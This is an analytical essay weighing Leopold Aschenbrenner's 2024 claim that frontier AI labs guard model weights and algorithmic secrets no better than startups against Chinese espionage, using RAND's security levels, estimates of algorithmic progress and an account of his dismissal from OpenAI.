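# The claim that frontier AI labs have only startup-grade security against Chinese espionage

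## Who made the claim, and what must one know to judge it?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called Situational Awareness. In one chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", he wrote that the leading American AI companies guard their work about as well as an ordinary startup, that Chinese intelligence could easily steal it, and that the companies cannot fix this without the government.

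Aschenbrenner came to the subject as an AI researcher. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he graduated from Columbia University at 19 and then worked at the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed in 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far smarter than any person. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, though he blames a memo in which he had criticised the company's security. Two months later he published the essays, 165 pages in all, and launched a hedge fund that bets on companies likely to gain from AI. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

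He had worked in research at one lab for about a year. He admits in Situational Awareness that he cannot fully say what protection against a determined state would take, and he refers readers to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, for the details. That report also provides the best available standard for judging his claim.

### What a thief could take

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Someone who steals a finished model pays to run it but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report in question, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for producing some 750 words with a finished model.

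A state has further reasons to steal from AI labs. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which Aschenbrenner roughly estimates triples the cost of computing for Chinese labs. A stolen method that gets the same result with a third of the chips would offset that increase. He also expects AI to decide future military contests, which he thinks will make breaking into the labs every intelligence agency's top priority. He names the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, as the attacker.

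One of the two things worth stealing from an AI lab is a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Whoever copies the file can run the model without its maker's restrictions and monitoring. According to Nevo and colleagues, the thief otherwise needs only computers to run it on and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the file itself.

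Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, includes among them new model designs, ways of improving a model after its main training run, and techniques for running it more efficiently. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year.

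Stolen weights can be used at once, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen method has to be applied in training, where it improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided he has the necessary chips, data and engineers. Aschenbrenner therefore thought that methods needed protection immediately, while the danger of weight theft lay a few years ahead, when models might do AI research themselves. He conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would have done little for China in 2024.

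They also need a different kind of protection, mostly because of size. Frontier models run to terabytes. Suppose a lab keeps its weights behind hardware that lets out no more than one megabit per second. A one-terabyte file would then take about three months to leave the building, which gives the guards some time to notice. A 2,000-word description of a training method would take a tenth of a second, and a researcher who remembers it needs no connection at all. A lab can therefore protect weights by keeping few copies on few machines and by letting staff use the model through software that does not allow them to copy it. (The experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought useless and ruinous to legitimate work.)

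Methods are spread over source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires. Aschenbrenner recommends much the same. In Situational Awareness he estimates that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that perhaps dozens at a given lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

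He compares the labs with quantitative trading firms, whose employees told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. Those firms still keep their secrets, and he concludes that AI labs could too. But he offers the trading firms only as a model for resisting everyday industrial espionage, and the comparison doesn't show how those firms would fare against a determined intelligence service. Some AI methods also couldn't be passed on in an hour's conversation, because they are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code.

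A lab may protect its weights well and its methods poorly, or the reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it could even be reasonable for a lab to protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its methods at the second. Anyone who claims that the labs are or aren't secure has to specify which asset they mean.

### The RAND scale

*One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a RAND newsletter of 30 May, introduced RAND's security levels to the public just before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and on a list of 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-in.

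Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attack it should stop. The classes and levels are below, with one or two of the safeguards that RAND (2024) expects at each level.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop it | Typical safeguards |
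|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login; basic security training for new staff |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; a programme against insider threats |
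| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

The classes describe operations, and one country can mount several kinds. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful that such a state wants most. "Chinese espionage" against a lab could therefore mean a standard intrusion that the MSS runs alongside dozens of others, a billion-dollar campaign lasting years, or an approach to a single insider, meaning a person with authorised access to the company's systems or premises,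 including some contractors. Which of these the labs face depends on how much Beijing wants what they have. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped the importance of advanced AI and was not making its most extreme efforts.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. State-proof security, meaning protection that should hold against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, corresponds roughly to SL5, so no lab had it when Aschenbrenner wrote.

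### What "startup-grade" could mean

RAND's scale has no startup level, but SL1 is close to one. To estimate how often each kind of attack would succeed, Nevo and colleagues assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available defences, which they equate with SL1. The experts gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of succeeding against such a company through social engineering, which means tricking employees into letting the attacker in. They gave both standard and top-priority state operations a chance above 80 per cent. They gave bribery a 60 to 80 per cent chance of working for a crime syndicate and over 80 per cent for a top-priority state operation. They thought planting a spy as a job applicant was very unlikely to work for criminals, had a roughly even chance for a standard state operation, and had an over 80 per cent chance for a top-priority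 one.

These are averaged opinions, and "success" means a useful step towards the weights, which can be well short of obtaining them. Still, if a lab really were at SL1, the rest of Aschenbrenner's worry would need little further argument.

It is hard to tell whether he meant SL1, because "the security of a startup" has at least three meanings and he uses all of them. One compares the labs with other technology firms. He writes in Situational Awareness that the labs measure themselves against "random tech startups", which most naturally means that they protect themselves like any young software company and worse than a mature one. That would be SL1, or an incomplete SL2, and one could check it by comparing the labs' practices with those of other firms.

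He also means that security is weak relative to the value of what it protects, as when he writes that good security for a startup is nowhere near enough. In this sense a lab at SL3 is startup-grade too. It could stop a crime syndicate but would be two levels short if its models were worth a top-priority state operation. By this measure, a lab can strengthen its security every year and still fall further behind, since its models may gain value faster than its defences improve.

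The harshest version of the claim is that ordinary criminals could get in. Aschenbrenner writes that the labs can barely hold off "scriptkiddies", hackers' slang for beginners who run attack tools that other people wrote. On RAND's scale those are OC1 attackers, so a lab that barely stops them barely reaches SL1. This version is the easiest to check from outside. Amateurs and criminals are common and tend to boast about, sell or ransom what they steal, so if the labs were that weak, a number of thefts should be publicly known.

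The three meanings are easy to confuse. Proof that a lab could not withstand the MSS supports the second meaning but not the third, because even the best-protected bank in the world might not withstand the MSS.

### Four claims in one

The chapter runs together four statements that can be true or false separately.

The *description* is that lab security is at the level of a startup. It concerns only the labs, and the evidence for it comes from their practices: written policies, outside audits, testimony from people who worked there, and ratings on a scale like RAND's. A description that was accurate in June 2024 may not be accurate two years later.

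The *vulnerability claim* is that Chinese intelligence could easily get in. Its best-known wording, "trivially easy", comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes. Judging the claim requires knowledge of the attacker as well as the defender, for instance from tests in which hired experts try to break into a lab, or from the record of state operations against comparable companies. The claim could hold even if Aschenbrenner's description of the labs' security is wrong. A lab at SL3 has defences designed for criminals and insiders, and a standard state operation is a class above those. Its managers could therefore disprove the description without disproving the vulnerability claim, at least until "easily" is defined more precisely.

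The *penetration claim* is that Chinese intelligence has got into the labs, or soon will, and that decisive secrets will be lost. Andreessen assumes that China already downloads the labs' research and code every night. Aschenbrenner mostly makes a forecast that the key breakthroughs would leak within "12-24 months", meaning between June 2025 and June 2026. Only evidence of incidents can confirm the claim, such as indictments, company disclosures or statements by intelligence services. A lack of known incidents does not refute it. Nevo and colleagues write that most campaigns by advanced hacking groups run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The quality of Chinese models is poor evidence for the claim, because Chinese researchers may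 find the same methods on their own or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model and requires no access to its weights or network.

The *remedy* part of the claim is that only security run with or by the government can fix this. Supporting it requires showing that companies cannot do the job alone and that governments can do it better. The second point depends on the government's own record of keeping secrets, which Aschenbrenner grants is not perfect. The RAND reports bear mainly on the first. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 would likely take help from the national security community, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of the strictest protections for methods may be out of reach without it. But the government can help without taking control. It might vet a lab's staff and share intelligence with the lab while the company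 runs its own security. Aschenbrenner also thinks that private companies could probably defend themselves against what he calls "more normal" economic espionage. His argument for government involvement therefore concerns OC5 attacks, and it is only as strong as the reasons for expecting one.

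## How does the argument run, step by step?

Aschenbrenner wrote "Lock Down the Labs" as a call to action, so he states some of its premises only in passing and leaves others to neighbouring chapters. Put in order, the reasoning in Situational Awareness comes to this:

1. Advanced AI will decide which country is the strongest.
2. What a rival needs is easy to carry, since a finished model is a file and the key to a new training method fits into a conversation.
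3. The best intelligence services can break into almost anything.
4. Once Beijing understands what AI is worth, it will turn its services on the American labs with full force.
5. The labs measure their security against that of startups.
6. The labs are developing the methods that will lead to human-level AI right now.
7. Therefore China will obtain the decisive methods "in the next 12-24 months", and the finished models once they matter.
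8. Companies cannot stop a top-priority state operation alone, so only government help can prevent this.

He argues that AI will affect national power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

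His argument is urgent because he finds it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher, will arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that this forecast assumes solutions to several unsolved problems, including weak reasoning, a shortage of training data and models' tendency to make things up. Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. The best model then scored 43 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people average 84, and later models have passed that average. But he also argued that a later arrival would leave time for less drastic policies. That still holds for protecting model weights, because if AGI comes well after 2027, the labs will have longer to build defences around the models that matter.

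### Two thefts and two attackers

The list above ends in a single conclusion about theft, but Aschenbrenner describes two thefts that differ in almost everything.

He thinks the theft of methods is already happening and takes little effort. Researchers talk at parties, the labs keep documents on cloud services that are easy to hack, and a Chinese company could hire someone who knows the secrets. His deadline of 12 to 24 months applies to this kind of theft.

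He sees the theft of model weights as a future threat. He worries most that China will steal the weights of a model able to do AI research, just as such models begin to improve AI at runaway speed. China could then run many copies of the model and catch up from far behind. He expects an all-out operation to steal such a model, and he thinks the defences would take years to build because they require new hardware and differently designed data centres.

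Aschenbrenner's argument that labs need government help rests mostly on the difficulty of protecting model weights. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft to single digits. Aschenbrenner cites no such estimate for methods. He thinks a lab can defend them if it vets, separates and closely monitors the people who know the details, although he wants all research staff to work in government-grade secure rooms eventually. One could therefore agree with him that the labs were about to leak their methods without agreeing that only the government could stop it.

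Both arguments are valid, so any disagreement has to be about the premises. If an intelligence service that can break into almost anything makes a poorly defended company its top priority, it will very probably succeed in stealing from that company. If what it steals decides the balance of power, the loss is national.

### What the methods are worth

Aschenbrenner bases his claim that methods matter more than chips on how fast algorithms improve. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Situational Awareness, he estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude each year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, if American labs kept four years of methods to themselves, a Chinese lab would need 100 times the computing power to match them.

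He compares this with the roughly threefold cost that export controls impose on Chinese labs, a figure he derives from chip prices. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed like Nvidia's older A100. Nvidia's H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so the same computing power cost two to three times as much in China. He adds that chips make up only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling their price would roughly double the total. On cost alone, the comparison supports his argument more strongly than he claims. But export controls also limit how many chips China can get at any price, and he admits that nobody knew how many Huawei's manufacturer could produce.

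The yearly rate is the best supported part of the calculation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to more than 200 test results from language models and found the same eight-month halving time that RAND gives, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. They counted only improvements to the main training run, so the total rate may be higher. The table below uses their range to show how many times more computing power a rival would need at different lags in its methods.

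| Rival's lag in methods | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Aschenbrenner's rate | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 2 years | 3.3 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| 4 years | 11 | 64 | 100 | about 780 |

The assumed lag matters at least as much as the rate of progress. Aschenbrenner gets his tenfold and hundredfold values by assuming that, without espionage, Chinese labs would stay two to four years behind in methods. With a one-year lag, his own rate gives a factor of only about three, the same as he attributes to the chip controls.

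He expected a lag of years because the leading labs had stopped publishing. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable inventions, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power than most rivals. The labs can also keep a secret for a while. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, from the public for ten months, though Chinese intelligence may have known about it. But rivals seem to learn the labs' secrets even without stealing them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, rival labs repeatedly identify the key advances behind a new kind of model, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

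Lohn (2026), a Georgetown University researcher who studies AI and cybersecurity, testified to a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that by April 2026 Chinese models had tended to run about half a year behind the American leaders. That gap reflects differences in computing power as well as methods, so it does not directly measure the value of the secrets. It also includes whatever Chinese labs gained by theft or distillation, so it does not show how far behind they would be without either. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese AI engineers are innovative and that it would be a mistake to attribute their advances to theft alone. She also said that American AI companies are vulnerable to intrusions and insiders.

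Another way to value the secrets is to measure how much of the difference between existing models they explain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad knowledge and reasoning test. They separated the effect of computing power from progress shared by the whole field and from advantages specific to one developer. Shared progress, which nobody has to steal, cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, close to Aschenbrenner's rate. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so trade secrets may well exist, though this advantage showed up mainly in smaller models. Among the best models, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from computing power, which grew about 5,000-fold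 over the period.

These results are evidence against the idea that secrets alone could put one country 100 times ahead. They are less informative about the methods Aschenbrenner cared about most, because Mertens and colleagues calculated computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which misses much of what labs do after the main training run.

He also assumes that a method is worth as much to the thief as to the victim. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reason to doubt this. They trained small language models with the transformer, the design behind today's systems, and with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so it was worth more to whoever had more computing power.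 Several improvements combined also gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Their models were tiny, their conclusions about large ones are extrapolations, and a big Chinese lab would lose far less of the benefit than a small one. Still, some discount on 10x and 100x seems right.

Aschenbrenner's other reason for valuing the methods doesn't depend on this arithmetic. He thought the labs were running out of internet text to train on, and that past this "data wall" more computing power would no longer produce better models. A lab that found a way to train models without more text, as AlphaGo had learnt Go by playing against itself, could keep improving them, while a rival without the method would be stuck however many chips it bought. If so, the 100x estimate would be too low. But he is guessing that such a method exists, that American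 labs will find it and that Chinese labs won't find it independently. He grants "a very real chance" that progress will stall at the wall.

Sceptics say that a stolen recipe is of little use without practical know-how. Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, so they lack only the recipe, which someone could pass on in an hour's call. He calls the coming breakthroughs "the EUV of algorithms", after the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But Lohn uses the same machines as his example of something that is hard to build even from stolen designs, because the engineers who keep them running rely on decades of experience. Nobody in China has that kind of experience with EUV, but Chinese labs train large models every year, so Aschenbrenner probably has the stronger argument on this point.

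His own text raises a different difficulty. He writes that the labs were leaking a threefold advantage "all over the place" in 2024, yet he ranks Chinese models of that year with the second tier of American labs and notes that one matched GPT-4 more than a year later. Either the leaks were smaller than he believed or the leaked methods were not enough to catch up. He favours the second explanation because he thinks Chinese companies had bet less on AI. But in that case, stolen secrets would close the gap only if China also spent far more.

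### What security costs and what a leak costs

Some people at the labs object that strict security would slow research. Aschenbrenner answers that it is better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen.

Suppose American and Chinese labs start level, and that over two years the American labs would make two years' worth of progress while the Chinese labs, without stealing, would make one. The American lead would then be one year without theft and zero if China stole everything. If security measures slowed the American labs by 10 per cent but stopped all theft, they would make 1.8 years' worth of progress and lead by 0.8 years, a fifth less than with neither theft nor security measures.

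So he can be right even if the labs aren't losing everything. In this example, perfect security is worth the slowdown if the labs would otherwise lose more than a fifth of their lead. The result is much more sensitive to the size of the slowdown. If security slowed the labs by 25 per cent, they would have to be losing more than half their lead for it to be worthwhile, and at 50 per cent they would have no lead left to protect.

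Aschenbrenner doesn't say where the 10 per cent comes from. The figure is plausible for the less demanding measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest levels of protection for methods would impose a minimal burden. The highest levels, which Aschenbrenner wants the labs to reach, involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to reshape how an organisation works, and to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights would.

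He calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, meaning that each party acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off. If only one of three labs with roughly the same methods accepts the slowdown from tighter security, it falls behind the other two, and China steals the methods from them anyway, so the country gains nothing. The country keeps its lead only if all three tighten security together, and no lab can bring that about by itself. This is a good argument for rules that bind every lab, but it doesn't show that the government should run their security, because a common standard would also solve the problem.

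He also expects the government to demand a crackdown sooner or later, and argues that labs that had tightened security gradually would then lose less research time than labs that started from nothing.

Other critics accept that secrets will leak but think the United States can stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner has three replies. First, China might build more data centres. The largest will need enormous amounts of electricity, and he notes that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. With equal methods and more power, China could win. Second, he thinks a narrow win would be dangerous. A country with a lead of a year or two could spend six months making sure a powerful system was safe, but it would not dare to if its lead were only a month or two. Third, weak security would let Russia, Iran and North Korea steal the same secrets.

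The point about safety is the strongest of these, because it holds even if the United States wins. The point about construction is hard to reconcile with the rest, because if computing power can decide the race, methods are less dominant than he says elsewhere. The results of Mertens and colleagues support this, and they conclude that no country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to computing power.

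### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner qualifies his argument in several places, and summaries that keep only the alarm lose something important.

He grants that GPT-4's weights were hardly worth stealing, that Beijing was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts and that trading firms manage to keep their secrets. He also sees plenty of "low-hanging fruit" and says the labs would be much better protected against ordinary Chinese economic espionage if they copied the practices of secretive hedge funds or guarded their secrets as well as Google guards customer data. He considers all of this "well within their abilities".

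Together, these concessions change what the 12-to-24-month forecast means. If Beijing was not yet trying its hardest, the forecast requires the methods to leak to ordinary espionage, which he thought companies could resist by themselves. The forecast therefore depends largely on whether the labs would take fairly easy precautions. He thought they would not, because they had refused even basic measures that had any downside for them.

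Aschenbrenner's own historical example fits this reading. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists made a faulty measurement of their own, had nothing to check it against and turned to heavy water, which he says doomed their bomb project. One small secret shaped the race, but the danger was that Fermi would publish it, so the story shows little about how to keep a secret from spies.

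### What his statements rest on

| Kind of support | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personal observation | Lab staff agree that security matters, joke that they will all end up "in a bunker", and put commercial interests first | Apparently his time at OpenAI, extended to all the leading labs |
| Personal observation | Thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting or separation | No source given; he had worked at one of the labs |
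| Observation mixed with hearsay | Researchers talk about secrets at San Francisco parties | No occasion or secret named |
| Hearsay | China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme | One unnamed security expert |
| Hearsay | ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly every author of Google's Gemini paper | Unnamed friends |
| Public evidence | State hackers have stolen 22 million American security-clearance files and emails from Microsoft executives | Known incidents |
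| Public evidence | A Google employee took AI code, and Google DeepMind put its own weight security at "level 0" | An indictment and a company document |
| Public evidence | Better algorithms save about half an order of magnitude of computing power a year | Ho and colleagues, and earlier work on image recognition |
| Extrapolation | American secrets will be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power | That trend, plus an assumed lead of years |
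| Extrapolation | AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency | His expectation that governments will come to share his view of AGI |
| Extrapolation | Key breakthroughs will reach China within 12 to 24 months | All of the above |

The public evidence is mostly about attackers and the pace of research. He relies mainly on what he saw or heard to describe conditions inside the labs, and on one anonymous expert for the claim that companies can't protect their weights alone. If the story about ByteDance's emails is true, they show a company recruiting openly, which is legal and need not involve an intelligence service. Andreessen acknowledges that he is only assuming the nightly downloads happen.

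### From what states can do to what will happen

The weakest step is the one from the general power of intelligence services to a prediction about these particular companies.

Aschenbrenner's list of past operations shows that skilled attackers can defeat very good defences. But it leaves out failed operations and the resources the successful ones required, and it covers many attackers. The intrusion into an isolated atomic weapons programme is presumably Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. RAND's estimates suggest that even a leading cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time. China's ability to steal from a lab is therefore weak evidence that it would use one of those operations to do so.

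Lohn's testimony is the most useful evidence on that question. In April 2026, almost at the end of Aschenbrenner's 24 months, he judged that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". By then the best models had become useful for hacking. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws, from general release, so theft was the only way for China to learn what it could do. Even so, he calls the incentives mixed. China's government blocks American AI services, and its companies try to spread cheap, good-enough models widely, while the American labs compete to have the best. But he does not doubt that China is working to acquire American expertise, chips and models.

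Even a determined intelligence service must still find the method that matters among thousands of experiments, get it out before rivals discover or publish it, and have the chips to exploit it. Suppose China had an 80 per cent chance of deciding to try and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these three steps. If the chances were independent, all four would go its way only about 41 per cent of the time. That would be an alarming risk, but it is far too low to justify saying that China "will" succeed.

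Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that China needs only one leak. If five labs held the same secret and each had a 30 per cent chance of losing it within two years, the chance that at least one would lose it is 83 per cent. But this reply works only if the labs hold the same secrets, and in Situational Awareness he predicts that their methods will diverge because they no longer publish them. The more they diverge, the more a thief's success depends on breaking into the right lab at the right time.

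## What did he see himself, and how far does insider testimony carry?

Most of what Aschenbrenner says about conditions inside the labs comes from his year at OpenAI, which ended in a quarrel partly about security. He gave his account of the dispute in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in June 2024.

### The memo and the dismissal

In 2023 he wrote an internal memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and says most of them found it helpful. After what he calls "a major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that management was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed it about security. Human resources then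 gave him an official warning for going to the board. He says someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He admits he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

In spring 2024, a few months after OpenAI had promoted Aschenbrenner, a lawyer took him aside for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked about November 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI then searched his files and messages and found the leak it gave as its main reason for dismissing him.

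By his account, the leak was a document more than six months old in which he had collected ideas about safety and security on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he says was normal at OpenAI at the time, after first removing a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answers that his team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. He says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he hadn't at first remembered who received the document, and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders.

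Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, oversimplifies his claim. He told Patel that the leak was the main charge and that the memo made the penalty worse. He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not already been warned over the memo.

### OpenAI's version

The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the dismissal, was first to report that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It was not clear what either was alleged to have leaked. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Izmailov's firing fits a hunt for leaks somewhat better than revenge for Aschenbrenner's memo, though the two cases may have been largely unrelated.

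OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* (Al-Sibai) reports that OpenAI told Business Insider it shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. OpenAI issued a direct denial in July 2024. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

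The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company could welcome an employee's concerns, punish him for taking them over his managers' heads, and later count that punishment against him. Its spokesperson could then say that his concerns did not lead to his firing, while he could say that the memo did. Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that OpenAI might defend itself by saying he had gone outside the chain of command, but Patel also thought it odd for a company to object when an employee informs the board, whose job is to oversee it. The wording of the warning and of the dismissal would show which account is nearer the truth. The blogger thezvi sided with Aschenbrenner in *OpenAI #8* but cautioned readers that they had heard only one side and could not know what it left out.

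Aschenbrenner and OpenAI also disagree about the incident. The New York Times connected his memo with an intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. CryptoSlate quotes Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI had dealt with that incident and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner says the incident came weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. If OpenAI has its dates right, either he meant a different incident or he has the order wrong. According to a note on Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. Since neither account identifies the incident, outsiders cannot judge whether it justified his alarm.

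None of this settles how good the security was, since whether OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner fairly is a separate question from whether he was right about its defences. OpenAI's statements do confirm that he raised concerns inside the company. Bourgeois disputed his description of its security, but mostly in general terms. Matt Knight, the head of security, told the New York Times that OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was "on a journey" to understand the risks and become more resilient. Aschenbrenner could accept that without retracting anything in his memo, because it describes efforts to improve, not how secure the company was. According to The Star, news of the 2023 intrusion also led other employees to fear that China could steal OpenAI's technology and to ask how seriously the company took security.

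### What he could see from his job

The New York Times calls Aschenbrenner a technical program manager and others call him a researcher. Neither job would have put him in charge of the company's defences. He could see which documents and code his own account opened, where colleagues kept their notes, how freely they talked, and whether anyone had checked his background. He could also see how managers reacted when he asked for stricter rules, and his testimony is most useful on this point. He told Patel that managers called security their top priority but never gave it priority when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs.

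He was badly placed to judge hidden defences. Security teams have good reason not to tell researchers which downloads set off an alarm, what traffic they record or what the FBI has told them. An employee may notice that he can open a sensitive folder but not know that someone reviews every visit to it. He also would not normally know whether an intruder had already got in unless the company told its staff.

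He had even less evidence about the other labs. When Patel asked how easy it would be to steal unpublished training methods, Aschenbrenner said it was "all extremely easy". His evidence was Google DeepMind's "level 0" and the indicted Google employee, who had got the code past the company's monitoring by copying it into Apple's note-taking app and exporting it as PDFs. He then reasoned that Google probably had the best security because of its infrastructure, that the other labs were startups, and that startups are easy to steal from. This is a sensible guess, but it could be wrong about a particular lab, because a company of several hundred people with a few secrets may find it easier to restrict access than a company of Google's size.

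He may have known more than he could say. Employees owe their company confidentiality, and a former employee who published the details of a security hole would help thieves exploit it. So the lack of detail about OpenAI in the interview and in Situational Awareness doesn't show that he had none, but readers can't count evidence they haven't seen.

### A grievance and a fund

Aschenbrenner has an obvious grievance and money at stake. Goldman reports that his fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025 and that he has put almost all his wealth into it. Its disclosed holdings included chipmakers and a power company, which would profit from a national rush to build AI. That gives him a reason to exaggerate how soon AGI will come and how much depends on it, but much less reason to exaggerate how badly the labs guard their secrets. Leaks at OpenAI don't raise the value of his shares,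 and security rules that slowed the labs might even lower it.

He also has personal ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He is engaged to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and used to share a home with Sholto Douglas, a researcher there. But his essay doesn't exempt any American lab from its criticism, even implicitly, so any bias towards Anthropic is hard to detect.

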